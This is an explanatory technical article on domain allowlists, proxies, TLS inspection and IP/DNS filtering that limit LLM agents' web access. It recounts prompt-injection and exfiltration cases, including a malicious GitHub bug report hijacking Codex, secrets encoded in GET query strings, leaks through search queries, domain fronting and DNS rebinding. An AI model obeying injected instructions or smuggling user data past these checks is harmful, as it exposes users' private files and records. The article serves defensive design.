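# Domain allowlists for web fetching by LLM agents

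## How an agent reads the web and what an allowlist restricts

A domain allowlist is a list of the only internet domains that a program may contact. Vendors of AI agents have built such lists into their products because an agent may open a web page written to deceive it, and a deceived agent may send its user's files or messages to the page's author. An agent with an allowlist can still be deceived, but the author's server is probably not on the list, in which case the agent can't send the data there. The list also excludes most of the web, which hardly matters for an agent that installs software packages but matters a great deal for one that researches questions by reading what it finds.

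### Agents and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a web page or run a program on its own. Developers build an agent by connecting the model to software that can, and letting the two take turns. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The definition includes a goal because it gives the loop a stopping point.

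A tool here is an operation that a developer offers to the model, with a name and a description of its inputs. A tool call is the model's request to use it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, as the page stood on 24 November 2026, describes the sequence for the company's Claude models. The model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other code, on the developer's side or on Anthropic's servers, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues with another tool call or its answer.

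Opening a web page is one such operation. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* (version of 23 June 2026), the model calls the fetch tool by name with a single web address and receives the page's text, its title and the time of retrieval. An average page of 10 kilobytes adds about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to the conversation.

The model can only request a fetch. Ordinary code determines whether to send it, and that code can enforce a rule no matter how persuasive the model's input is. The weakness is that the result of a tool call goes into the same conversation as the user's instructions, so once the agent has opened a page, the model's input includes a stranger's words.

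### What happens when an agent requests a page

An agent looking for the installation guide for version 3 of a program might fetch the URL `https://docs.example.com/guides/install?version=3`. *What is a URL?*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, explains each part of such an address. The scheme, `https`, sets the protocol, in this case the encrypted version of HTTP. The hostname, `docs.example.com`, identifies the server. The path, `/guides/install`, identifies a page on that server, and the query, `?version=3`, gives the server extra values to use as its owner chooses. Some URLs also end in a hash sign and an anchor, which marks a spot within the page and which the client never sends to the server. Domain allowlists check the hostname and mostly ignore the rest.

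To fetch a page, the client (a browser, or the code behind a fetch tool) first looks up the hostname in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to get the numerical address of a machine. It then opens a connection to that machine through an exchange of three short messages, as MDN's *Populating the page* describes. For an `https` address, the client and the machine next negotiate encryption under a protocol called TLS. The client then sends the request, which can be very short. The example in MDN's *How the web works* has two lines, one with the word GET and the path, and the other with the hostname.

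The server may answer with the page, an error, or a redirect, which points the client to a different address. Chrome for Developers' *Inside look at modern web browser (part 2)* explains that another request then begins. The new address can have a different hostname, so checking only the first hostname may let an agent reach a site that isn't on the allowlist.

Encryption protects the exchange from eavesdroppers along the way, but the destination server can still read all of it, including the path and query it needs in order to answer. In *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*, Miessler (2015) warned web developers that servers often log the addresses clients request, and that nobody can be sure where the logs end up.

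### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. An attacker uses prompt injection to take control of an agent, often to exfiltrate data.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, includes an example of such an attack (as of 9 May 2026). A user asks Codex to fix a bug and gives it a link to the bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code and where strangers can usually file reports on public projects. The report contains a script that supposedly produces an error, along with a request to run it and provide the output. When Codex opens the report and runs the script, the script sends an outside server the latest saved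 change to the user's code.

OpenAI describes the leaked data as the last commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a saved change. Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, posted the day the feature launched in June 2025, called it the user's most recent commit. His description is more accurate, since the command in the example normally outputs the changed lines of code along with the note. Nobody had to break into anything, because the agent was allowed to read the code and found the instruction in a place where its own user had sent it.

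The usual explanation for why a model would obey a bug report is that it doesn't separate instructions from data. David C gives this explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The developer thinks of the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases that programmers can prevent by keeping user input strictly apart from commands. Current models enforce no such separation, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

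He says that training the model and marking outside text as untrusted both help, but only make an attack less likely to succeed. He thinks less of filters for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. He advises relying more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and an allowlist is one of these.

### How a page request carries data out

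The script in the Codex example uploads its data with POST, a method clients use to submit content. OpenAI offers a setting that would block this upload by limiting the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are methods for retrieving things or asking about them. Exfiltration would still be possible, because a request to read a page also sends the page's address to the server.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a URL to steal private data. The attacker gets the model to request an address on the attacker's server, with the data written into the query. The server logs the full address, including the data, even if no page exists there. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or previews a link.

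Making the fetch tool simpler does not close this route, because the address alone can carry data out. According to the documentation that Anthropic had online on 2 December 2026, the model in Claude Desktop's Cowork and Chat modes supplies only the target address for a fetch and cannot add headers, a request body or credentials. Anthropic's fetch tool for developers capped addresses at 250 characters in June 2026, which still leaves room for a password or a home address, and an agent can make more than one request. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reported that Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through page requests alone, using a vulnerability that Anthropic has since fixed.

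### Allowlists and blocklists

Egress is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment for another host, including both uploads and page requests. GitHub's *Security Architecture* (3 February 2026) describes a firewall for agents that run in automated software pipelines. It reduces egress control to the question "which domains can this agent talk to?"

An administrator can limit which domains an agent may contact with either an allowlist or a blocklist. An allowlist names the only domains the agent may contact, while a blocklist names the domains it may not contact and leaves all others open. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's fetch tool accepts either list, but not both in the same request.

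A blocklist lets the agent reach any domain that isn't on it. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, and no blocklist will contain it that day. An allowlist blocks the new domain from the start, so the person who writes the list doesn't need to know which sites are bad. That person does need to foresee every good site, because the agent cannot open one that is missing, even if the task depends on it.

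People who write allowlists leave out some sites that agents need. OpenAI says that finding the right domains for Codex "might take some trial and error", and offers a ready-made list to start from. The list had 71 entries by Willison's count in June 2025 and still had 71 in May 2026. Nearly all of them are places from which programmers download code, packages or developer tools. The list includes no newspapers, academic journals or statistics offices, so it suits building software but is nearly useless for finding out what happened in a court case. In its post on links, OpenAI also says that rigid lists of trusted sites fit badly with how people use the web, because people don't stay on a handful of famous sites, and that frequent warnings train them to click through without thinking.

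### Limiting what an agent reads and where it can send

Companies use allowlists to limit what an agent reads, so that hostile text and malicious software do not reach it. They also use them to limit where the agent can send data, so that an agent under someone else's influence cannot leak it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced network limits for the coding agent Claude Code, claims that they prevent a hijacked agent from leaking sensitive information or downloading malware. GitHub's April 2026 documentation for the Copilot coding agent adds that, even without an attacker, Copilot might behave unexpectedly and leak code.

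One list can serve both purposes because a fetch sends out an address and brings back a page, but it does not serve them equally well. If the user in the bug report example has switched on OpenAI's ready-made list, Codex still reads the hidden instructions because GitHub is on the list, but the upload fails because the outside server is not.

This is probably typical, because hostile text can turn up wherever strangers can write, including on many respectable sites. Some of it reaches the agent without a fetch, like the CV that a candidate submits in David C's example. Designers therefore plan for injections that succeed. OpenAI describes a check for when an attacker has already manipulated the agent. It detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and the product then either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

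Anthropic makes the bolder claim that Claude Code's sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network) leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". That can be true only if no domain on the allowlist will pass data on to a stranger, which is hard to guarantee for a long list. Anthropic also points out that the network limit depends on a limit on files. An agent that can change any file on the machine could escape the sandbox, and the allowlist would no longer restrict it.

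For a research agent, the two purposes conflict. Its user wants it to read widely but has little desire for it to send anything to anyone. To get a page, however, the agent must send the address to the server that holds it, so a rule that limits where the agent can send data also limits what it can read.

### A page found and then refused

Suppose a company gives its staff Claude Desktop, with the model running at an outside cloud provider, and leaves the allowlist empty. An employee asks Claude what a new regulation requires, and Claude calls the search tool. According to Anthropic's December 2026 documentation, the allowlist does not apply to searches, which go to a search service rather than to the sites themselves. The search therefore returns titles, addresses and short extracts as usual, and the results include the regulator's own page with the full text. When Claude calls the fetch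 tool with that page's address, the app blocks the request. In its Cowork and Chat modes, the app blocks every fetch while the list is empty, unless the company has routed fetching through its own server.

In *Network egress issues*, a thread on the Mac Power Users forum, a Claude Cowork user quoted the message "Access to this website is blocked by your network egress settings." The user owned the site and had already added it to the permitted sites, but it stayed blocked until they started a new task. Developers who call Anthropic's fetch tool directly get the error code `url_not_allowed` instead.

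In the company's case, Anthropic's remedy is to add the hosts of the pages that searches return, or to set the list to a single asterisk, which allows every host. If the company manages the configuration centrally, only an administrator can make either change, and the administrator would have had to think of the regulator's site before anyone asked about the regulation.

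## Searching and fetching are different kinds of access

The employee in that example could find the regulator's page but couldn't read it, because searching and fetching contact different parties. A search sends words to a search service, which already holds a record of the page, while a fetch sends a request to the regulator's server. A company can allow one and block the other, sometimes without meaning to.

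### Four routes to the web

A web search tool sends a query to a search service, which compares it with an index it built earlier and returns a list of results. A fetch requests the contents of one address, which the model supplies. Many agents also have a shell, a command line for running programs, and some of those programs open their own network connections. For instance, `curl` downloads or uploads whatever its command specifies. In a browser session, the agent controls a real browser that loads a series of pages, runs their scripts, and can stay logged in from one page to the next.

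The table gives the usual arrangement for each route, though products differ.

| Route | Machine that opens the connection | What the other end can see | Text that reaches the model | Does a domain list normally apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | The model provider's server, or an app or server that the customer runs | The search service sees the query. The sites in the results normally see nothing. | Titles, addresses and extracts, and with some tools much more of each page | The egress allowlist usually does not. Some search tools have a separate filter on results. |
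| Fetch of one address | The model provider's server, or the user's device | The site sees the full address, the network address of the requesting machine and usually the name of the client software. | The text of the page, up to a length limit | Usually yes |
| Request from the shell | The sandbox, or the user's computer if there is no sandbox | The site sees the address and anything else the command sends, including files and passwords. | Whatever the program prints | Yes inside a sandbox that limits the network, often not outside one |
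| Browser session | The machine that runs the browser | The site sees every page load, click and form entry, and any account that is logged in. Other hosts that supply images or scripts see requests too. | The page after its scripts have run, as text or as a screenshot | It depends on the product |

Anthropic warned in an older version of its fetch documentation that site owners may keep any data included in a fetched URL, even when Anthropic has agreed to retain none of the customer's data.

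A browser can show an agent pages that a simple fetch tool can't read. As of June 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool for developers did not support sites that build their pages with JavaScript. But a browser may need to reach several hosts to load one page. In the preview pane of Claude Desktop's Code sessions, a web page can load content only from the device itself and from hosts on the allowlist, according to Anthropic's documentation of 2 December 2026. If the page needs a font from another host, the administrator has to add that host to the allowlist, which also lets the agent's shell reach it.

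### Where Claude Desktop runs each request

In the example, an outside cloud company, which Anthropic calls the inference provider, runs the model. Anthropic's December documentation describes several ways to give Claude a search tool.

With provider-side search, the inference provider runs the query on its own machines. The query travels over the connection the app already uses to reach the model, so the customer's firewall needs no extra rule. Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry both work this way.

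An administrator can instead configure a search server built into the desktop app. It works with every inference provider, including Amazon Bedrock, and sends queries to a search company (Brave, Tavily or Exa) or to the customer's own search server. The requests start on the customer's machine, which is called client-side execution, so the customer's firewall must allow them.

The egress allowlist covers fetches and the commands that the agent runs in its sandbox, but neither kind of search. Provider-side search runs on the provider's computers, and the built-in search server runs in the app, outside the sandbox. The app's connections for signing in and reaching the model are also exempt. An administrator might leave the list empty in the belief that this cuts Claude off from the web, but the app may still send employees' search terms to Brave. To stop searches, the administrator has to disable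 the search tool by name.

In the Cowork and Chat modes, the app's main process sends fetch requests from the user's device. It checks each address against the allowlist before sending the request, and does the same for the target of any redirect. In Code sessions, each entry on the list becomes a rule that permits fetches from that host, but the list does not block fetches from other hosts. The list does restrict sandboxed shell commands in Code sessions. On Windows, however, these sessions run shell commands without a sandbox, so the commands can reach any host that the company's network permits.

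According to Anthropic's instructions for customers who run their own search server, the server has 15 seconds to answer. The app drops any result that has no address, uses at most 10 results and cuts each snippet to 600 characters. One search can therefore supply at most 6,000 characters of snippets, or about 1,500 tokens at the rate Anthropic uses to estimate the size of web pages. That is less text than an average web page, and far less than a 500-kilobyte research paper, which has about 125,000 tokens by the same estimate.

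Where a request runs also affects who can monitor it. A company can use its firewall to monitor where client-side requests go, but not the connections that the provider's servers make. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that sent private email data directly from OpenAI's cloud, where the victim's network defences could not detect it. Customers who use provider-side tools therefore depend on the provider's controls.

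### Domain filters on the Claude API and OpenAI's web search

Developers can also call Claude from their own programs through Anthropic's API. Anthropic then runs both the search and fetch tools on its own servers, and each tool takes its own list of allowed or blocked domains, according to Anthropic's *Server tools* (copy of 23 November 2026).

A developer could restrict fetching and leave search open, which would produce the same mismatch as in Claude Desktop. Giving both tools the same list removes most of the mismatch, because search then returns only pages on domains that the agent may open. Entries with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, still cause a mismatch because they work in the search tool but never match any address in the fetch tool. With that entry in both lists, the agent would find the blog's posts but fail to open them.

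A page removed by a search filter is easier to overlook than a refused fetch, because nothing in the conversation shows that the page exists. After a refused fetch, the agent can at least report that there is a page it could not read. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* (28 November 2026), a search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error, so an agent with a narrow filter could easily conclude that nobody has written about the subject.

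OpenAI combines searching and reading in one tool. OpenAI's *Web search* (23 November 2026) lists three actions: `search` runs a query, `open_page` opens a page, and `find_in_page` searches within a page. Opening pages requires a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The developer can allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100. OpenAI's example, a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

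OpenAI describes this filter as a way to limit results and does not specify whether it also applies to `open_page`. The filter may not always work for searches either. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. This is one user's report, and it concerns a blocklist, but it is probably worth testing the filter before relying on it for security.

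### Secrets in search queries

An agent can put a secret into a search query, and none of these lists prevents that. Claude Desktop's egress allowlist does not cover searches, and a search filter restricts the results but not the query.

OpenAI's *Deep research* (June 2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that reads customer records from a company's sales database and searches the web for background on each customer. One page it finds contains hidden instructions to include the current record in its next search, and the agent's next query contains the customer's name and email address. The tool call in the example is a search, which sends its words to the search service, so OpenAI's conclusion that the data has gone to the attacker's site doesn't quite follow. The attacker would still need a way to see the query or to get the agent to open an address as well.

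Site owners can sometimes see queries, because Google's Search Console shows them the searches for which their site appeared in the results. Heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that the consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić found entries there that looked like ChatGPT prompts. TechSpot reported their explanation that the leaked queries began with the address of an OpenAI page, which Google split into search words, so sites that ranked highly for those words saw the queries in their reports. OpenAI said that a glitch had affected a small number of queries and that it had resolved the problem. According to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the theory that ChatGPT was taking results from Google.

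Search queries can also reveal private information when nobody has attacked the agent. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, ChatGPT may use information from a user's connected services to inform its web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer could learn from such searches. They wrote 1,001 chains of questions about synthetic company documents and a fixed collection of web pages. In most chains, the agent needs both sources, and the answer to one question supplies a term for the next. A second model, acting as the observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained.

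In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company, Lee's Market. The answer, 15%, is in an internal document. The agent's next web query is about a different question that involves the 15% figure. Each query looks harmless alone, but an observer who sees all three can guess that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

When the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training the model only for accuracy raised the rate to 51.8%, apparently partly because the model then searched more. A prompt that warned about leaks lowered it only to 25.5%. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised revealing queries during training, the rate fell to 6.5%, and accuracy was almost as high as with training for accuracy alone (58.1% of chains solved, against 59.3%). The retrained model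 searched about a third more often than the original (5.1 web queries per chain, against 3.8), but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers designed the questions to provoke leaks, and their observer saw every query from one task in isolation, whereas a real search service receives queries from many customers at once. The service is also usually a business the customer has chosen, so it is less worrying than an attacker's server. The results still show that an agent can disclose private facts while doing exactly what its user asked.

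Companies have some control over who sees the search queries. In Claude Desktop, the inference provider always sees them because the model writes them. According to Anthropic, a company can keep the search service inside its own network by connecting the app to an internal search index. It can also log every search, although the log omits the query text unless the company chooses to include it.

OpenAI recommends splitting the work into two requests (documentation of 3 December 2026). The first uses web search to collect the public facts and has no access to private records. The second can read the private records but has no web access. This keeps the records out of both search queries and URLs, as long as the public part of the work doesn't depend on the private part. The mixed chains in MosaicLeaks often don't meet that condition, and neither does a lawyer's search for precedents that resemble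 a confidential case.

### Searches that return full text and fetches from a cache

Some search tools return much more than snippets. According to Anthropic, each search result on the Claude API consists of an address, a title, the date the site was last updated and a block of encrypted content. The developer's program can't read that block but has to send it back with the next message so that the API can decrypt it for the model. Anthropic doesn't say how long the block is. In the documentation's example, a single search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, the model takes in 6,039 tokens. Some of those must be the request and the tool's instructions, but the rest is probably much more than a list of short extracts. Newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that removes irrelevant content before it reaches the model. OpenAI instead lets developers choose a low,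 medium or high amount of content from search results, but doesn't promise an exact number of tokens.

Even a tool that returned whole pages would count as search under an egress allowlist, because the search service would supply the text and the agent would send nothing to the site. But the agent could then read any page in the search index, including hostile ones, even if the allowlist correctly blocked every fetch. A company that wants to control what its agent reads therefore has to filter searches as well as fetches.

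When a fetch tool returns a page from its cache, a store of pages it retrieved earlier, the model gets the full page but the site may receive no request. Anthropic's fetch tool keeps a cache, and the company warned in June 2026 that the text may not be the latest version. The tool's domain filter presumably still applies, since the model still requests a particular address. Each result includes its retrieval time, which is worth checking for pages that change often, such as price lists or draft laws.

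OpenAI's *Web search* page for its Agents API (September 2026) describes a `live` search mode and a `cached` one. The `cached` mode searches saved web content without accessing the live internet, but the search service still receives the query text.

### What a snippet can support

A snippet is decent evidence that a page exists and contained roughly those words when the search service last read it. It can also settle a simple question if it contains the whole fact. In Anthropic's example, Claude answers that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The citation can show up to 150 characters of the cited text. Here, they include Shannon's dates of birth and death and break off in a list of his professions, so a reader can confirm the birth date but not the town. Claude may well have seen the town elsewhere in the search result, but the reader would have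 to open the page to check.

Snippets are much weaker evidence for anything that depends on the surrounding text. If the extract from the regulator's page states that firms must report an incident within 72 hours, the page might still exempt small firms two paragraphs later, or the sentence might describe an earlier draft of the rule. A snippet also can't show that a page omits something, and it is rarely long enough to explain how a study reached its result. Because search services tend to choose extracts that match the query, an agent that searches for a claim will tend to get sentences that resemble the claim, even from pages that dispute it.

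Designers of research agents mostly treat snippets as a way to decide what to read. The agent in MosaicLeaks receives titles and snippets, picks five documents and reads them before it answers, although Gurung and colleagues ask it for only one to five words. Anthropic describes the same order for its own tools, in which Claude searches, fetches the most promising results in full and then analyses them.

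Someone checking an agent's answer can often tell whether the agent opened the pages it cites. OpenAI's tool records `search` and `open_page` as separate actions, and the Claude API lists each fetch separately in its response. OpenAI can also return a list of sources, but that list includes every address the model consulted and is often longer than the list of citations, so it doesn't reliably show which pages the agent read in full. If an answer has a dozen citations but the record shows no opened pages, the answer is based on the text in the search results.

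## Where a request is checked

When an agent opens a page instead of relying on a snippet, up to five pieces of software may check the request before it reaches the site. Each covers only some of the agent's traffic, so another layer may still block a site after a user adds it to one list, and the agent may still reach a site by a different route after an administrator removes it.

### From the tool to the company firewall

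The earliest check is a parameter on the tool itself, such as the domain list that developers can give Anthropic's fetch tool. The list covers only that tool, so if the agent also has a shell, the list doesn't restrict what `curl` can contact.

The next place a request can be checked is the agent program, which passes the model's tool calls to the tools and can apply permission rules to them. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (2 June 2026) describes such rules for Claude Code. The program evaluates them before a tool runs, and they can cover every tool, including the fetch tool and the Bash shell. For a shell command, however, the program has little information beyond the command's text. A rule that permits `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, also permits whatever those tests do, which can include uploading files.

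A proxy outside the sandbox checks connections instead of commands. In Claude Code, the operating system stops sandboxed commands from using the network directly. According to Anthropic, they can reach it only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which leads to the proxy. The restriction also covers every program a command starts, so the test could upload its files only to a host the proxy allows. OpenShell, sandbox software from the chip maker NVIDIA, also checks which program is making the connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* (May 2026), the destination and the program must match the same policy entry. An administrator can therefore let the installer `pip` reach the Python package index but block `curl` from the same host.

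When an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, a firewall there usually checks its requests. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request from its Copilot agent, GitHub (25 August 2026) adds a warning to the pull request, the page where the agent proposes its changes. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Blocked requests are harder to recognise at E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents. Its firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to allow the destination, so a program may report an open connection to a blocked host even though no data gets through. E2B (25 November 2026) recommends checking for a real response, such as an HTTP status code.

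The last check is at the company's perimeter firewall or proxy, through which traffic leaves its network. Docker's software runs programs in isolated environments called sandboxes, and Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* describes how it can forward sandbox traffic to such a proxy. According to Docker, the sandbox's policy controls which destinations the agent may contact, and the corporate proxy routes the traffic there. But many corporate proxies also block some sites, so they can block a host that the sandbox's policy allows. The perimeter firewall can't check requests that tools make from the model provider's servers.

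### One HTTPS request through a sandbox proxy

Suppose an agent uses `curl` to request `https://docs.example.com/guides/install?version=3` from inside a sandbox with a proxy.

1. `curl` finds the proxy's address in an environment variable, a setting that programs receive when they start. In OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026), the default address for Codex is port 3128 on the local machine.
2. `curl` connects to the proxy and sends a short message, called CONNECT, that contains the hostname `docs.example.com` and the port number 443.
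3. The proxy compares the hostname with its list. If the list doesn't include it, the proxy returns an error, typically with the status code 403, and the site never receives anything.
4. If the list includes the hostname, the proxy looks up the site's numerical address and opens a connection to it.
5. `curl` starts to negotiate encryption. A proxy without TLS inspection copies the encrypted data in both directions and can't read it. A proxy with TLS inspection answers in the site's place, decrypts the request, checks it and sends it on through a second encrypted connection.
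6. The page comes back the same way. If the site answers with a redirect to another hostname, the client has to start again at step 2, so the proxy checks the new hostname too.

The first step fails if a program ignores the proxy environment variable. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user's tests could not reach an outside service and failed with a network unreachable error. Another user replied that requests from Node, which runs JavaScript, have to use the proxy variable. Adding the domain to the allowlist would not fix this error, even though it looks like a missing connection or a blocked domain.

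Some firewalls don't depend on the program's cooperation. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, reads the hostname from the first bytes of the TLS negotiation, which the client sends unencrypted. This also works for database connections that an ordinary web proxy would break. E2B uses the same method on port 443, and on port 80 it reads the hostname from the unencrypted web request. On other ports, E2B can filter only by IP address.

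TLS inspection requires a certificate that the client will accept as the site's own. According to its documentation, microsandbox, another sandbox program, sets up a certificate authority, an issuer of certificates, and adds it to the issuers that programs in the sandbox trust. When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the proxy intercepts the negotiation and generates a certificate for the connection, so it can read the whole request.

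| Part of the request | Example | Without TLS inspection | With TLS inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname and port | `docs.example.com`, 443 | Readable, as the client states them | Readable, including the hostname inside the encrypted request |
| Method | GET | Hidden | Readable |
| Path and query | `/guides/install?version=3` | Hidden | Readable |
| Headers and body | Passwords, uploaded files | Hidden, apart from their approximate size | Readable |

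A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the client states, but the encrypted request may name a different site on the same servers. Anthropic warns that this technique, called domain fronting, may work against Claude Code's built-in proxy, which doesn't decrypt traffic. A company that wants to inspect traffic has to supply its own proxy and install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox.

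A proxy that decrypts traffic may still check only part of it. According to Docker's *Network policies* (March 2026), its proxy decrypted HTTPS by default, but the proxy's rules covered only hosts, ports and IP addresses. The proxy also used decryption to insert login credentials into requests for certain services, so the agent never held those credentials and couldn't leak them. Docker has since replaced the commands described in that document.

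Inspection also breaks some programs. E2B decrypts traffic only for hosts where the customer has asked it to modify requests. It warns that Node.js and the Python library Requests may reject its certificate because they keep their own lists of trusted issuers. Docker's March version let users exempt a host from decryption in such cases, but the proxy could then check only the hostname and port.

### Limits on HTTP methods

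The Codex setting that limits an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS blocks POST, as well as PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which clients use to replace, change or remove resources. A research agent can still do most of its work, since reading a page normally takes only GET, although some sites use POST for their search forms.

HTTPS encrypts a request's method, so a proxy has to decrypt the request to limit which methods an agent uses. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* gives an example policy that lets `curl` use only three HTTP methods with GitHub's API, and the proxy decrypts each request to check its method.

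Docker's newer proxy can also apply rules to methods and paths, according to Docker's *Policy concepts* (25 October 2026). It then evaluates each request separately, even when a client sends several over one connection, and blocks any connection it can't inspect. A plain rule that allows a host allows every method and path on it, so adding a second rule that allows only GET probably restricts nothing. To make the host read-only, an administrator would have to leave out the plain rule or deny the other methods.

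The limit doesn't stop an agent from putting data into the address of a GET request. A hijacked agent could, for example, request this page:

`https://docs.example.com/guides/install?version=3&ref=bWVldGluZyBhdCBub29u`

The last value is the phrase "meeting at noon" in Base64, a common way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The server will probably ignore the extra value and return the usual page, but it has still received the message. The path can carry data in the same way.

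An administrator can also try to restrict the address. One of NVIDIA's examples allows GET requests to a download address only if a value called `slug` matches `skill-*` and the version number starts with 1 or 2. Because of the asterisk, a request could still carry a secret after the hyphen. A fixed list of permitted values would let a request carry much less information, but nobody can write such a list for a research agent because its addresses come from search results.

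The method limit is still useful with an allowlist. On GitHub, for example, publishing a comment takes a method such as POST, so the limit would stop a hijacked agent from posting a secret where the attacker can read it. A secret in the address of a GET request would still reach GitHub's servers, but the attacker normally can't see their logs. The limit helps very little if the attacker controls an allowed host.

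### Filtering by name lookup and by IP address

A firewall can also filter name lookups by answering only those for listed hostnames. An ordinary program then gets no numerical address for an unlisted site and can't connect. But a program that already has the address doesn't need the lookup, so this filter works only together with a rule that restricts connections.

Allowing name lookups can create an opening in an allowlist. When a customer's allowlist contains a domain, E2B also permits all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public lookup server, even if the customer puts that address on the deny list. Customers can close the opening by specifying an empty list of lookup servers. Programs then need a local file that matches each hostname they use to an address. Any public address works, because E2B routes web requests by hostname. Tensorlake, another sandbox vendor, offers a setting that blocks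 lookups along with all other traffic unless the customer lists the lookup server's address.

An IP filter compares the destination's numerical address with a list of ranges. For example, `192.0.2.0/24` means the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. The filter works for any protocol and doesn't need to decrypt anything, but it can't distinguish sites that share an address. Vercel points out that a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains. If `docs.example.com` shares its address with 500 other sites, allowing that address allows all 501 sites, and blocking it to stop one harmful site also blocks the documentation.

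The IP addresses of large sites also change as their hosts move traffic between servers, so an IP rule can stop working even if no one edits it. Tensorlake's hostname rules follow these changes automatically. But E2B warns that allowing one hostname on a content delivery network, which serves copies of many customers' sites, can also allow access to other destinations on that network.

IP filters are better suited to private networks, which use known ranges of addresses. By default, Docker's March version blocked eight ranges of private and local addresses and left the rest of the internet open. Codex checks IP addresses as well as hostnames, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026). It looks up a hostname's IP address before allowing the request, and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a private address, even if the hostname is on the allowlist.

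This check defends against DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a domain changes its DNS record so that an allowed name leads to a machine inside the user's network. OpenAI says the check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The record could change again between the check and the connection, unless Codex always connected to the exact address it had checked. In Docker's March documentation, one passage says that explicitly allowed hosts skip the IP check for speed, but another says that the proxy checks the addresses of allowed domains too.

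### How layers and routes combine

A layer binds a route if someone has switched it on and the route's traffic passes through it. On any one route, the agent can reach a host only if every binding layer allows that host. The agent's total reach is the union of what it can reach on each route. If $A_\ell$ is the set of hosts that layer $\ell$ allows, and $L(r)$ is the set of layers that bind route $r$, then

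$$\text{reach}(r)=\bigcap_{\ell\in L(r)}A_\ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{total reach}=\bigcup_{r}\text{reach}(r).$$

A route that no layer binds can reach every host on the internet, however strict the lists on the other routes are.

Suppose an agent on an employee's laptop has a fetch tool and a sandboxed shell, and both connect from the laptop. A permission rule applies to the fetch tool, a sandbox proxy to the shell, and the company's firewall to both.

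| Host | Permission rule (fetch only) | Sandbox proxy (shell only) | Company firewall (both) | Reachable by fetch? | Reachable by shell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Yes | Yes |
| `regulator.example` | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Yes | No |
| `pypi.org` | Refuses | Allows | Allows | No | Yes |
| `news.example` | Allows | Refuses | Refuses | No | No |

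The agent can reach three of the four hosts. If the company removed `docs.example.com` from the permission rule, the agent could still download the page through the shell. Adding `news.example` to the sandbox proxy's list would not make it reachable, because the company firewall blocks it on both routes. But if the company switched to a fetch tool that runs on the model provider's servers and kept the same permission rule, the tool's requests would not pass through the company firewall. The agent could then open `news.example` without a change to any list.

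A domain list can also exist without being enforced. The local version of Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that turns on a proxy with domain rules. The rules apply only when both are on. If network access is off, the proxy does nothing. If network access is on but the proxy is off, access is unrestricted, according to OpenAI's June documentation.

Adding an allowlist to a layer can open more hosts, while adding another layer to the same route can only block some. According to Docker's *Local policy* (21 November 2026), a destination is open if any rule allows it and no rule denies it. GitHub similarly merges an organisation's allowlist for Copilot with the one for each code repository. When rules conflict, a deny rule wins in Docker and Codex, but an allow rule wins in E2B.

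### Traffic that a check does not cover

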